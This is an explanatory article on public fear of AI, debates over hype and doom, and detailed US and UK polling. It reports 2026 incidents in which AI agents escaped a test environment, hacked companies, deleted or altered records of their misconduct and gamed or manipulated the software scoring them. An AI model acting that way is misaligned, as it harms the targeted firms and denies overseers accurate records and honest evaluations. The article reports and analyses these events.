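# Public fear of AI: hype, panic and the charge that concern is indoctrination

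## The dispute over why people fear AI

Public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from everyday worries about jobs, fraud and surveillance to the belief that AI could one day kill everyone. People disagree about how well founded these fears are, as they do with most new technologies. With AI, they also argue unusually hard about whether people became afraid by examining the evidence or because someone with something to gain frightened them.

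The dispute depends largely on which harm a speaker means. In its widest sense, AI risk is any serious harm from AI. Present harms are those people already suffer, such as lost jobs, biased decisions and fraud. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who accept every documented present harm may still reject claims about existential risk, because those claims are forecasts about systems that nobody has yet built.

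Speakers do not always keep to this vocabulary. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in an interview quoted by Salon that AI in autonomous weapons and the damage AI companies could do to the climate are what is "really existential." Some events are also hard to classify. When an AI system breaks into a company's computers, the company suffers a present harm, but some observers also see the break-in as an early, small case of lost control. Most of the events of 2026 were of this kind.

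### The parties

The leaders of the companies that build AI also issue many of the gravest warnings about it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all voiced concerns.

The AI safety community, which is partly inside these companies, is made up of the researchers, funders, forums and organisations that work on preventing AI catastrophe. Many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Others came from the rationalist movement, which grew up around online writing about how to think more accurately and took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. People move between the companies and the wider community. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, reported that in September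 2026 one researcher from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Critics who focus on AI's present harms, including Gebru, regard talk of extinction as a distraction from what companies are doing now. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has argued this for years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, takes a similar view. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argued that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that constant attention to the end of the world has made the situation worse.

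Industry optimists think the alarm is excessive. The most prominent is Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on. David Sacks, a podcaster who advises President Donald Trump on AI, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who expects AI catastrophe). Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

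Politicians do not divide neatly by party over AI. Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, have made light of the danger, while the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon planned a joint event for "pro-human" AI, according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. The public has grown more worried, and in 2026, 52 per cent of American adults told the pollster Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

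### July to October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing a large number of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Early accounts mentioned a single rogue agent, but two reports corrected them on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from investigators at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The investigators put the number of agents in the attack at about 700, and OpenAI accepted the figure, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. A figure of 1,200 also circulated, but it includes all the agents that used an unsanctioned message board.

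Some of the findings bear on the later dispute over motives. Both reports described agents that tried to delete or alter records of their own misconduct. OpenAI also found cheating on tests unrelated to hacking, including one that involved a spreadsheet, and disclosed that agents had broken into its own systems on 19 July. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that after the agents found the test answers, they kept coordinating and tried to understand and manipulate the software that would score them. OpenAI reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers".

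The independent investigation had limits. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't. METR and Redwood also belong to the AI safety community, so a reader who distrusts that community is unlikely to see them as neutral. OpenAI's own report supports the main facts, which should reassure such a reader unless OpenAI gains from looking dangerous, as some critics believe it does.

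By mid-September, according to The Nation's count, Anthropic had also admitted that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI had confirmed further intrusions, including one at RubyGems, a code repository widely used in the software industry. The researchers who uncovered the RubyGems intrusion found about 2,000 malicious packages and an attempt to steal credentials. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

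On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right about what insiders believe. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

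Both men limited their warnings to future systems, a qualification that many retellings left out. As International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Hubinger wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and damage infrastructure. Both fear superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human, and in particular a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Coxon also told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

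Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

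Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others, and said he was not asking anyone to stop training models. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support.

Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same day, he telephoned Huang during a live interview, and the two agreed over the loudspeaker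 that there was too much alarm.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. The monitoring covers biological and chemical threats, and IANS, in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, noted that it also covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, as the agents had done in July. The commitments are voluntary, and NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), pointed out that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the president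 had changed his mind, though it fits poorly with the word "hoax".

In November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Sanders and others responded with new demands for regulation, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

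### Two readings of the same events

The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, treated the summer's incidents as proof of danger. Its article compares them to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are many more. It is addressed largely to fellow progressives who had dismissed the reports as marketing. The article argues that nobody had explained how a man who denounces his employer as he leaves could be advertising for it, and that outside investigators had forced many of the disclosures. It adds that if the companies were trying to win over the public with warnings of catastrophe, polls suggested they were failing. The article concedes that years of such warnings from executives have not deterred investors, but finds no clear sign that the warnings attracted them.

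The article concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. The evidence partly supports this. The incidents are good grounds for thinking that companies cannot reliably contain their agents and that some agents will break rules to pass a test. They do not by themselves make extinction likely, but the article's case does not depend on that, because it argues that criminals or hostile states could direct a similar swarm at water systems without any rogue AI.

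Philip Ball, a science writer, reached nearly the opposite view in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine *Prospect* on 7 October. He treats the extinction threat as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a junior researcher, could set off a political scramble, since Coxon said nothing new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described the danger in a 2014 book, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had done so again in 2025. In Ball's account, the public has been "groomed for years" to respond with awe. Technology companies cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and journalists, who have few means of questioning such claims, let the companies set the terms of debate. Ball does not accuse the people giving these warnings of lying, but suspects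 that they have come to believe the myth themselves.

The two writers trace the September alarm to different events, which affects how they explain it. If it began with a thread that repeated old claims, the claims cannot explain the alarm, so one looks to the media and the industry for a cause. If it began with a series of break-ins, it looks more like an ordinary response to news. Both probably contributed. Coxon's thread drew more than 125 million views, but it reached people who had been reading about rogue agents for six weeks.

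Some readers accept neither account. Two self-described sceptics of technological doom wrote Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose title refers to the habit of giving the probability of AI catastrophe as a single number. They see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but still regard such agents as powerful tools that can do terrible damage. They want attention on how that damage might actually happen.

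### Three charges, and the question of truth

In these exchanges, critics repeatedly make three charges against people who warn about AI. The first is that warnings help AI companies by making their products look powerful to investors or by bringing about rules that favor the leading firms. The second is that warnings raise the status of the people who give them. The third is that people fear AI because an industry, a community or a long run of stories taught them to, not because they reasoned their way to it.

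The most common charge is that fear of AI serves business interests, but its supporters disagree about what those interests are. Bender wrote in 2023 that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", because claiming that software could take over the world makes it sound amazing. Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a Trojan horse". On the same day, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy, which is hard to reconcile with Vance's suspicion that they stood to gain. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to hold China back, as Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

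Even if true, none of the three charges would settle whether AI is dangerous. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is false is an error philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Alberto avoids it by taking Amodei's worries at face value, whatever their origin, and looking for weaknesses in the proposal itself.

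Motives matter when a listener has to take someone's word. Few people can check Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by giving it and how he came to hold it. But critics can examine the record of what the agents did in July without settling who profits. Marcus makes a similar distinction about Coxon. He rejects the prediction of extinction, yet he defends Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported story that he was a Democratic operative. He argues that Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies think, but that some of his other claims lie outside his expertise.

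It is hard to keep arguments against AI risk separate from attacks on the people who believe in it. In early October, the well-known rationalist blogger Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker exchanged open letters over which of the two Pinker had been doing. Pinker said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

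People who dismiss fears of AI may also have motives for doing so. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay because a slower build-out of AI could reduce demand for chips and data-centre materials. Huang's company sells those chips, so he has at least as clear an interest in a calm public as Amodei has in a worried one, but that doesn't determine whether he is right.

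## What the public thinks and how it has changed

Ball holds that the technology industry has groomed the public to respond to AI with awe. The Nation pointed to polls as a sign that the companies were winning nobody over. Pollsters have now asked enough questions to test both claims. In American polls taken within a month of each other in the autumn of 2026, 73 per cent of people were concerned about AI threatening human survival, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. These figures can all be right, because the pollsters asked about different things.

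Polls on AI measure at least four things. Worry is how a person feels about a possible outcome, and estimated probability is how likely the person thinks it is. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted. Policy preference is what people want companies and governments to do. A person's answer on one may not predict their answer on another. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent may worry about it a lot because the stakes are so high, while someone who considers it likely may rarely think about it.

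### Worry and estimated probability

The highest of the three figures comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Thirty-eight per cent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easy to agree with, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can still accept that it could potentially exist, and a threat to human survival may not end in extinction.

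Since 2023, YouGov has used a harsher wording, asking how concerned people are about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the survey that YouGov (2026) ran from 31 March to 2 April, 45 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, 28 points fewer than in the Quinnipiac poll. Part of the gap arises because YouGov let people say that they were not sure, and 18 per cent did, while only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents fell outside the four levels of concern. Among people who chose a level, about 54 per cent were concerned in YouGov's survey and 74 per cent in Quinnipiac's. The difference in wording and six months of news could both have contributed to the remaining 20 points, but nobody can tell how much each did, because neither pollster asked the other's question.

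Survey questions about concern are also ambiguous. Two respondents may both tick "very concerned" when one means how much the prospect of extinction troubles her after allowing for how unlikely it is, and the other means how terrible extinction would be if it happened.

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 9 to 13 October, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, people rated several possible consequences of AI's growth. A third saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems (73 per cent), the loss of many jobs (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 per cent) and greater economic inequality (54 per cent). Extinction ranked last of these five, behind harms that people can already see or easily picture.

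A month earlier, the research firm Public First had surveyed 2,064 adults for the news outlet Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds all three groups together, as Politico did. Without the moderate group, the total is 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent in the ABC poll. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two polls comes from which answers editors choose to count.

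People can also call a risk high without expecting the event. The catastrophe could still be unlikely on Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, yet few people would call that risk low. Answers can also depend on the time period, which most of these polls don't specify. In an earlier American survey that did, 9 per cent of people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent thought so within 50.

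People who fear for human survival don't all have rogue machines in mind, either. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but such harm could fall far short of extinction.

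### Good or bad for society

The effect of wording is clearest in two polls that Ipsos ran for different clients. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good. Three weeks earlier, Ipsos had polled 1,277 adults for Reuters. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, 39 per cent of them thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent called it positive. The other half were not sure or did not answer.

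The first poll suggests a divided country and the second a country with almost no enthusiasts. If the two samples are comparable, most of the people who hesitated in the Reuters poll would have called AI good when forced to choose, since the share calling it good could not otherwise rise from 11 per cent to 42. On this evidence, half the public has no settled view of whether AI is good for society, and their answers depend heavily on whether the pollster lets them say they are undecided.

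People also judge AI's effect on their own lives more favourably than its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally and 49 per cent said it was bad. YouGov found a wider difference in April 2026, when 46 per cent expected negative effects on society and 28 per cent expected negative effects on their own life. Most people don't report comparable harm at first hand, so their worry about society must come largely from what they have read, heard or inferred. That is compatible with Ball's account, but one would also expect it if people were reasoning from reliable news.

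### How often AI comes to mind

All these figures come from people a pollster had just reminded of AI. When researchers asked British adults to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, about 9 per cent named AI. Far more named climate change (58 per cent), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent) and pandemics (37 per cent).

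The result is similar when people have to choose between AI and other dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change and 26 per cent a pandemic. Across the Western countries that YouGov surveyed, only 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI among their choices. This is compatible with 45 per cent worrying about AI ending the human race, because people can say yes to any number of fears when a pollster asks about them one at a time. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, including an alien invasion, and one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine.

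The gap is just as wide in politics. In a May and June 2026 survey of voters by the magazine The Argument, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues. People who fully believed this would presumably rank AI higher. Many may be giving a pollster an impression they have never acted on or thought through. Others may believe the risk is real but see no way for their vote to affect it.

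Salience has probably risen since then. In the September Reuters poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But people can follow a story without voting on it, and none of the autumn polls repeated The Argument's question. When the magazine's staff discussed its survey, they warned that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, said he feared it would take a crisis to make the issue salient.

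### What people want done

The public clearly leans towards caution on AI policy, though how strongly again depends on the choices a poll offers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported an Associated Press-NORC poll from October in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. People can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs, schools or electricity prices, without considering extinction.

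When Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI models, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac also let people choose to slow development down, and 47 per cent did, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS reached the same conclusion, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the people who choose a pause over full speed would probably settle for a slowdown if they had that option.

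Quinnipiac also found 86 per cent in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Agreement this broad is common when a question names a benefit and only a vague drawback. Respondents to the Reuters poll faced a sharper choice between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73 per cent still said safety mattered more, against 23 per cent for staying ahead. This preference looks fairly sturdy, although no poll has included an estimate of what a slowdown would cost people in wages or savings.

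In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29 per cent did not have much. This is some evidence against the idea that AI executives have frightened the public into awe, since a public in awe of them would probably trust them more. The industry may still have spread the fear, because people can absorb a message while distrusting the messenger, but the result suggests that the prestige of its leaders is not what makes the fear persuasive.

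### Has opinion swung back and forth?

Two polls with different questions cannot show a trend, even if their subjects are similar. Comparable data over long periods are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, and most surveys give only a snapshot. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few on existential risk that a pollster has repeated in nearly the same words.

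The series begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults in April 2023. YouGov asked another 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published the results for March and June 2025.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
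|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% |

YouGov's later samples of about 1,100 people each have a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so a difference between two of them means little unless it exceeds 5 or 6 points. The dip in the winter of 2024–25 and the recovery by the following June are just large enough to count as real, but the two-point rise between June 2025 and April 2026 is too small. Over the three years, the total moved from 46 to 45 per cent.

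The first reading may also have been unusually high. YouGov took it during heavy news coverage of AI, days after well-known technologists and researchers had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. If so, concern in ordinary times has risen more than the table shows.

The share of Americans who were very concerned about extinction changed little. It was 19 per cent in April 2023, 18 per cent that November, 16 per cent in June 2025 and 18 per cent in April 2026. Most of the change came from a larger group who moved in and out of being "somewhat" concerned. Concern has fallen and recovered only once, which is not enough to establish a cycle.

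In March 2026, YouGov asked a similar question about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. The result does not belong in the series because some of those people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

Answers to YouGov's other repeated questions, most of them about harms short of extinction, have not all changed in the same way. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in April 2026. The share very concerned about deepfakes, meaning fabricated video and audio of real people, rose from 58 to 63 per cent in the spring of 2025 and was still 63 per cent a year later. The share of workers worried about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI has hardly changed. It was 35 per cent in July 2023, 36 per cent in April 2026, and 34 or 35 per cent in every reading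 in between.

The share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry is the only one of these measures that swings widely. It was 48 per cent in August 2024, 31 per cent in June 2025 and 41 per cent in April 2026. Answering requires a forecast about a labour market that few people can observe, which may be why the answers are so unstable. The same workers' fear for their own jobs stayed level throughout.

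The longest American series is Pew's question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center (2026) ran the latest survey from 22 to 28 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, while the share who were more excited halved from 18 to 9 per cent. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, when the figure was 38 per cent, and August 2023, when it was 52 per cent. It has stayed within a couple of points of that level since.

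The events of summer 2026 also changed general attitudes little. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll, although the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation both happened between the two polls. The Reuters figure for a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change that could be due to chance in samples of that size. In a separate Reuters/Ipsos item, 73 per cent were worried about increased use of AI in June 2026, up from 68 per cent in 2023 (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

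However, there is some evidence of a faster change in the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll taken for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. Fear of catastrophe could well jump while people's views of AI in their daily lives stay the same. Even so, answers to the repeated questions show that the public became more worried in 2023 and has mostly remained so, with no sign of swinging between alarm and dismissal.

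### Attention and attitude

The impression that public opinion swings wildly may come from confusing how much attention AI gets with what people think of it. In a 1972 article about the environment, the American economist Anthony Downs described changes in public attention as a five-stage "issue-attention cycle".

1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it.
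2. Dramatic events then bring alarmed discovery, together with a confident enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly.
3. People come to realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened by the cost or get bored, and another issue takes over the headlines.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets brief bursts of renewed interest. The agencies and laws that people created during the enthusiasm usually survive.

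The cycle does not show whether the problem is real. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than by the time the public took an interest. This makes attention a poor guide to how bad a problem is, so a fall in attention to AI would be poor evidence that the earlier alarm was mistaken.

Downs also held that only some problems go through the cycle. Most people must not suffer from the problem directly, the arrangements that cause it must benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it must not be exciting, or must no longer be. AI meets the first condition for now. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 74 per cent of Americans said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI. It also meets the second, given the money at stake. It fits the third badly, because AI companies keep releasing new systems and new incidents keep occurring.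 The public also lacks the confident enthusiasm of the second stage, since most Americans distrust the leaders of the AI companies and many trust neither political party to deal with AI.

Newspaper coverage gives the best long record of attention to AI. In a 2017 study, the computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz collected New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and had crowd workers label each paragraph about AI as optimistic or pessimistic and note the particular hopes and fears in it. The volume of coverage dropped at the end of the 1980s, when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed, and climbed steeply from 2009. The balance of tone hardly followed these changes in volume, and optimistic paragraphs outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout. Worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about work became more common in the later years, as did hopes for AI in medicine and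 education.

In that record, attention rose and fell while the underlying attitudes changed slowly. But the record covers journalists and their sources, and it stops six years before ChatGPT. The polls since then fit the idea only in part. General attitudes have been far steadier than the news, but the main change in the Pew series was a jump within a few months, just as attention soared. It seems that a burst of attention can shift opinion once, when a subject is new to most people, and that later bursts have less effect. No pollster has published a long run of identical questions on how readily Americans think of AI, so the part of the argument about public attention remains largely untested. Polls also cannot separate the effect of warnings from that of the incidents behind them, though experiments with different messages can.

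### Party

For several years Americans' views of AI had little to do with politics. In an October 2025 study, Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological research, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. The personal characteristics in its model together explained only 8 per cent of the variation. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise described AI as "not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

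Concern about AI ending the human race has risen among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026.

Democrats were also more concerned than Republicans in other polls. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the ABC poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

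Conservatives were about as worried about AI in September 2026 as in 2023, so there is no sign that Trump's "hoax" posts reduced their worry. He may have kept it from rising as liberals' did, or liberals may have grown more afraid of AI because he and the leaders of the industry had drawn closer together. The polls cannot distinguish these explanations. Democrats were already more pessimistic in April, five months before the posts, when 51 per cent of them and 41 per cent of Republicans told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society.

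The partisan divide is still shallow by American standards. CBS found that views of AI did not closely follow party lines. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of people who voted for Trump in 2024, and the same share of Harris voters, said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two groups differed mainly over whether the risk was significant. In the ABC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Asked which party they trusted on AI, 26 per cent of Americans chose the Democrats, 19 per cent the Republicans and 49 per cent neither.

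### Age and experience with AI

Age makes less difference than people often assume, and the pattern depends on the question. In YouGov's April survey, 39 per cent of adults under 30 and 53 per cent of those 65 and over picked "concerned" to describe their feelings about AI, while 22 per cent of the younger group and 5 per cent of the older picked "excited". Yet 44 per cent of each group expected bad effects on society. In the ABC poll in October, young adults were more negative, with 65 per cent of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, against 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Young people's views may have soured over the summer, but the differences between the polls could also come from their different questions. In the Pew survey, about half or more of every age group was more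 concerned than excited.

People who use AI regularly are more positive about it in general. In June 2025, 51 per cent of those who used it at least weekly expected it to benefit society and 27 per cent expected it to do harm, while in the public as a whole many more people expected harm than benefit. But frequent users were more concerned about extinction in an April 2023 YouGov poll, at 63 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used AI. In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 per cent overall.

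These figures are evidence against the idea that fear of extinction is simply fear of the unfamiliar, but they do not show that knowledge produces that fear. Frequent users in April 2023 were early adopters, who had probably read more of the debate than most people. Pollsters also relied on respondents' own estimates of how much they knew, which may not be very reliable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) drew on a survey of 5,154 adults and concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

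### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of about a third across the countries and 16 per cent in South Korea. YouGov's survey of Western countries found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than those in western Europe. They may hear more warnings because the leading American companies and their critics argue in English, but they also hear more of the industry's promises. The survey does not separate exposure to this debate from other national differences, such as trust in government or fear for jobs.

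People in Britain are worried about AI too, so the mood is not peculiar to American politics. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern there after the warnings of September 2026. King's College London (2026) had surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April, before any of the summer's incidents, and found that 41 per cent were afraid of AI, 48 per cent would rather avoid it and only 24 per cent thought it positive for humanity. Even so, 43 per cent expected to use it in future, and 26 per cent did not.

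## Hype and how warnings can feed it

Polls can measure how worried people are about AI, but not whether the claims that worried them were exaggerated. Hype means claims about a technology's power, good or bad, that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. Most people associate it with sales talk, but some critics think warnings can also be hype, and that a company may gain as much from calling its product dangerous as from calling it brilliant.

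### How a promise works

Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology change what people do, whether or not the promises come true. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that people convert promises into requirements. When someone claims that a technology could do something valuable, funders, customers and officials take an interest. Money and staff follow, and the backers want the general promise turned into specific milestones. Researchers who took the money now have to deliver, and rivals feel they must join in or fall behind. Backers give more support if the results at each milestone match the promise. If the results fall short, the promoters lower the claim, postpone it or change its subject, and the backers leave if the shortfall continues.

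According to Bakker and Budde in *Technological hype and disappointment*, hype about hydrogen fuel cells drew companies out of a "waiting game" and started a race to innovate. It also started a race to make the boldest claims, and disappointment followed.

An exaggerated promise about a technology can partly bring about its own success, because it attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) set out the research on this in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies it to essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper adds that the people closest to a technology often claim the authority to say which futures are possible, which is close to Ball's complaint about the AI industry.

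Like a promise, a warning is a claim about the future that can attract money, recruit researchers and oblige governments to act. People who believe a promise help to fulfil it, so it looks truer in hindsight, whereas a warning may look false because people believed it and prevented the harm. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a warning was hype, unless one knows how people responded to it.

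### The hype cycle

The best-known model of hype comes from Gartner, a company that advises businesses on which technologies to buy. Its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first "hype cycle" in 1995, as a curve of expectations over time. After a trigger, such as a breakthrough, expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations". When the technology disappoints, expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, then level off on a "plateau of productivity".

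Fenn originally meant the curve as a caution to buyers, though she also warned that waiting too long could be fatal. Pollock and Williams, who interviewed her for their book *After Hype*, argue that Gartner later came to treat hype as something clients could time and exploit. Gartner makes money by advising those clients, so it has an interest in the cycle being predictable.

*Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes the investor Michael Mullany, who went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the hype cycle. He thinks people believe in the cycle because they remember the overhyped technologies that eventually succeeded.

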